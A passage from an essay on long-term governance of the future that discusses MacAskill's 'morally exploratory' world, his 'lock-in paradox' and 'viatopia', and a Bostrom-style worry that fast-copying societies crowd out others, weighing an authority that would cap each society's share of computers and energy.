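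MacAskill has looked for arrangements that avoid both dangers. In *What We Owe the Future* he argued for a "morally exploratory" world, where many societies try out different values and people can move freely to those they prefer. He said this would need some permanent rules, for example against one society conquering the others or closing its borders to people who wanted to leave. People might therefore have to lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values, which he called a "lock-in paradox". More recently he has proposed aiming for "viatopia", a stage from which society could go on to reach an excellent future without first deciding what that future should be. Such a society would keep the risk of catastrophe low and its options open.

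This is more attractive than either extreme. Free movement between societies would let people escape a tyrant, but by Bostrom's argument it would not stop the society with the most copies from crowding out the rest. The permanent rules would therefore also have to limit how fast a society could multiply, or at least how much of the unclaimed universe it could take.

An authority that only enforced each society's share of computers and energy would be much less powerful than one that judged which lives were worth living. It could count computers and measure energy without inspecting anybody's mind. Each society could spend its share on leisure or on work. All-work societies would still exist, and a eudaemonic society would still have to stop its own members from becoming like them. But it would not have to grow as fast as its neighbours to survive. The authority would need enough force to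 stop the strongest society from breaking the rules, and that would also be enough to conquer the weaker ones.
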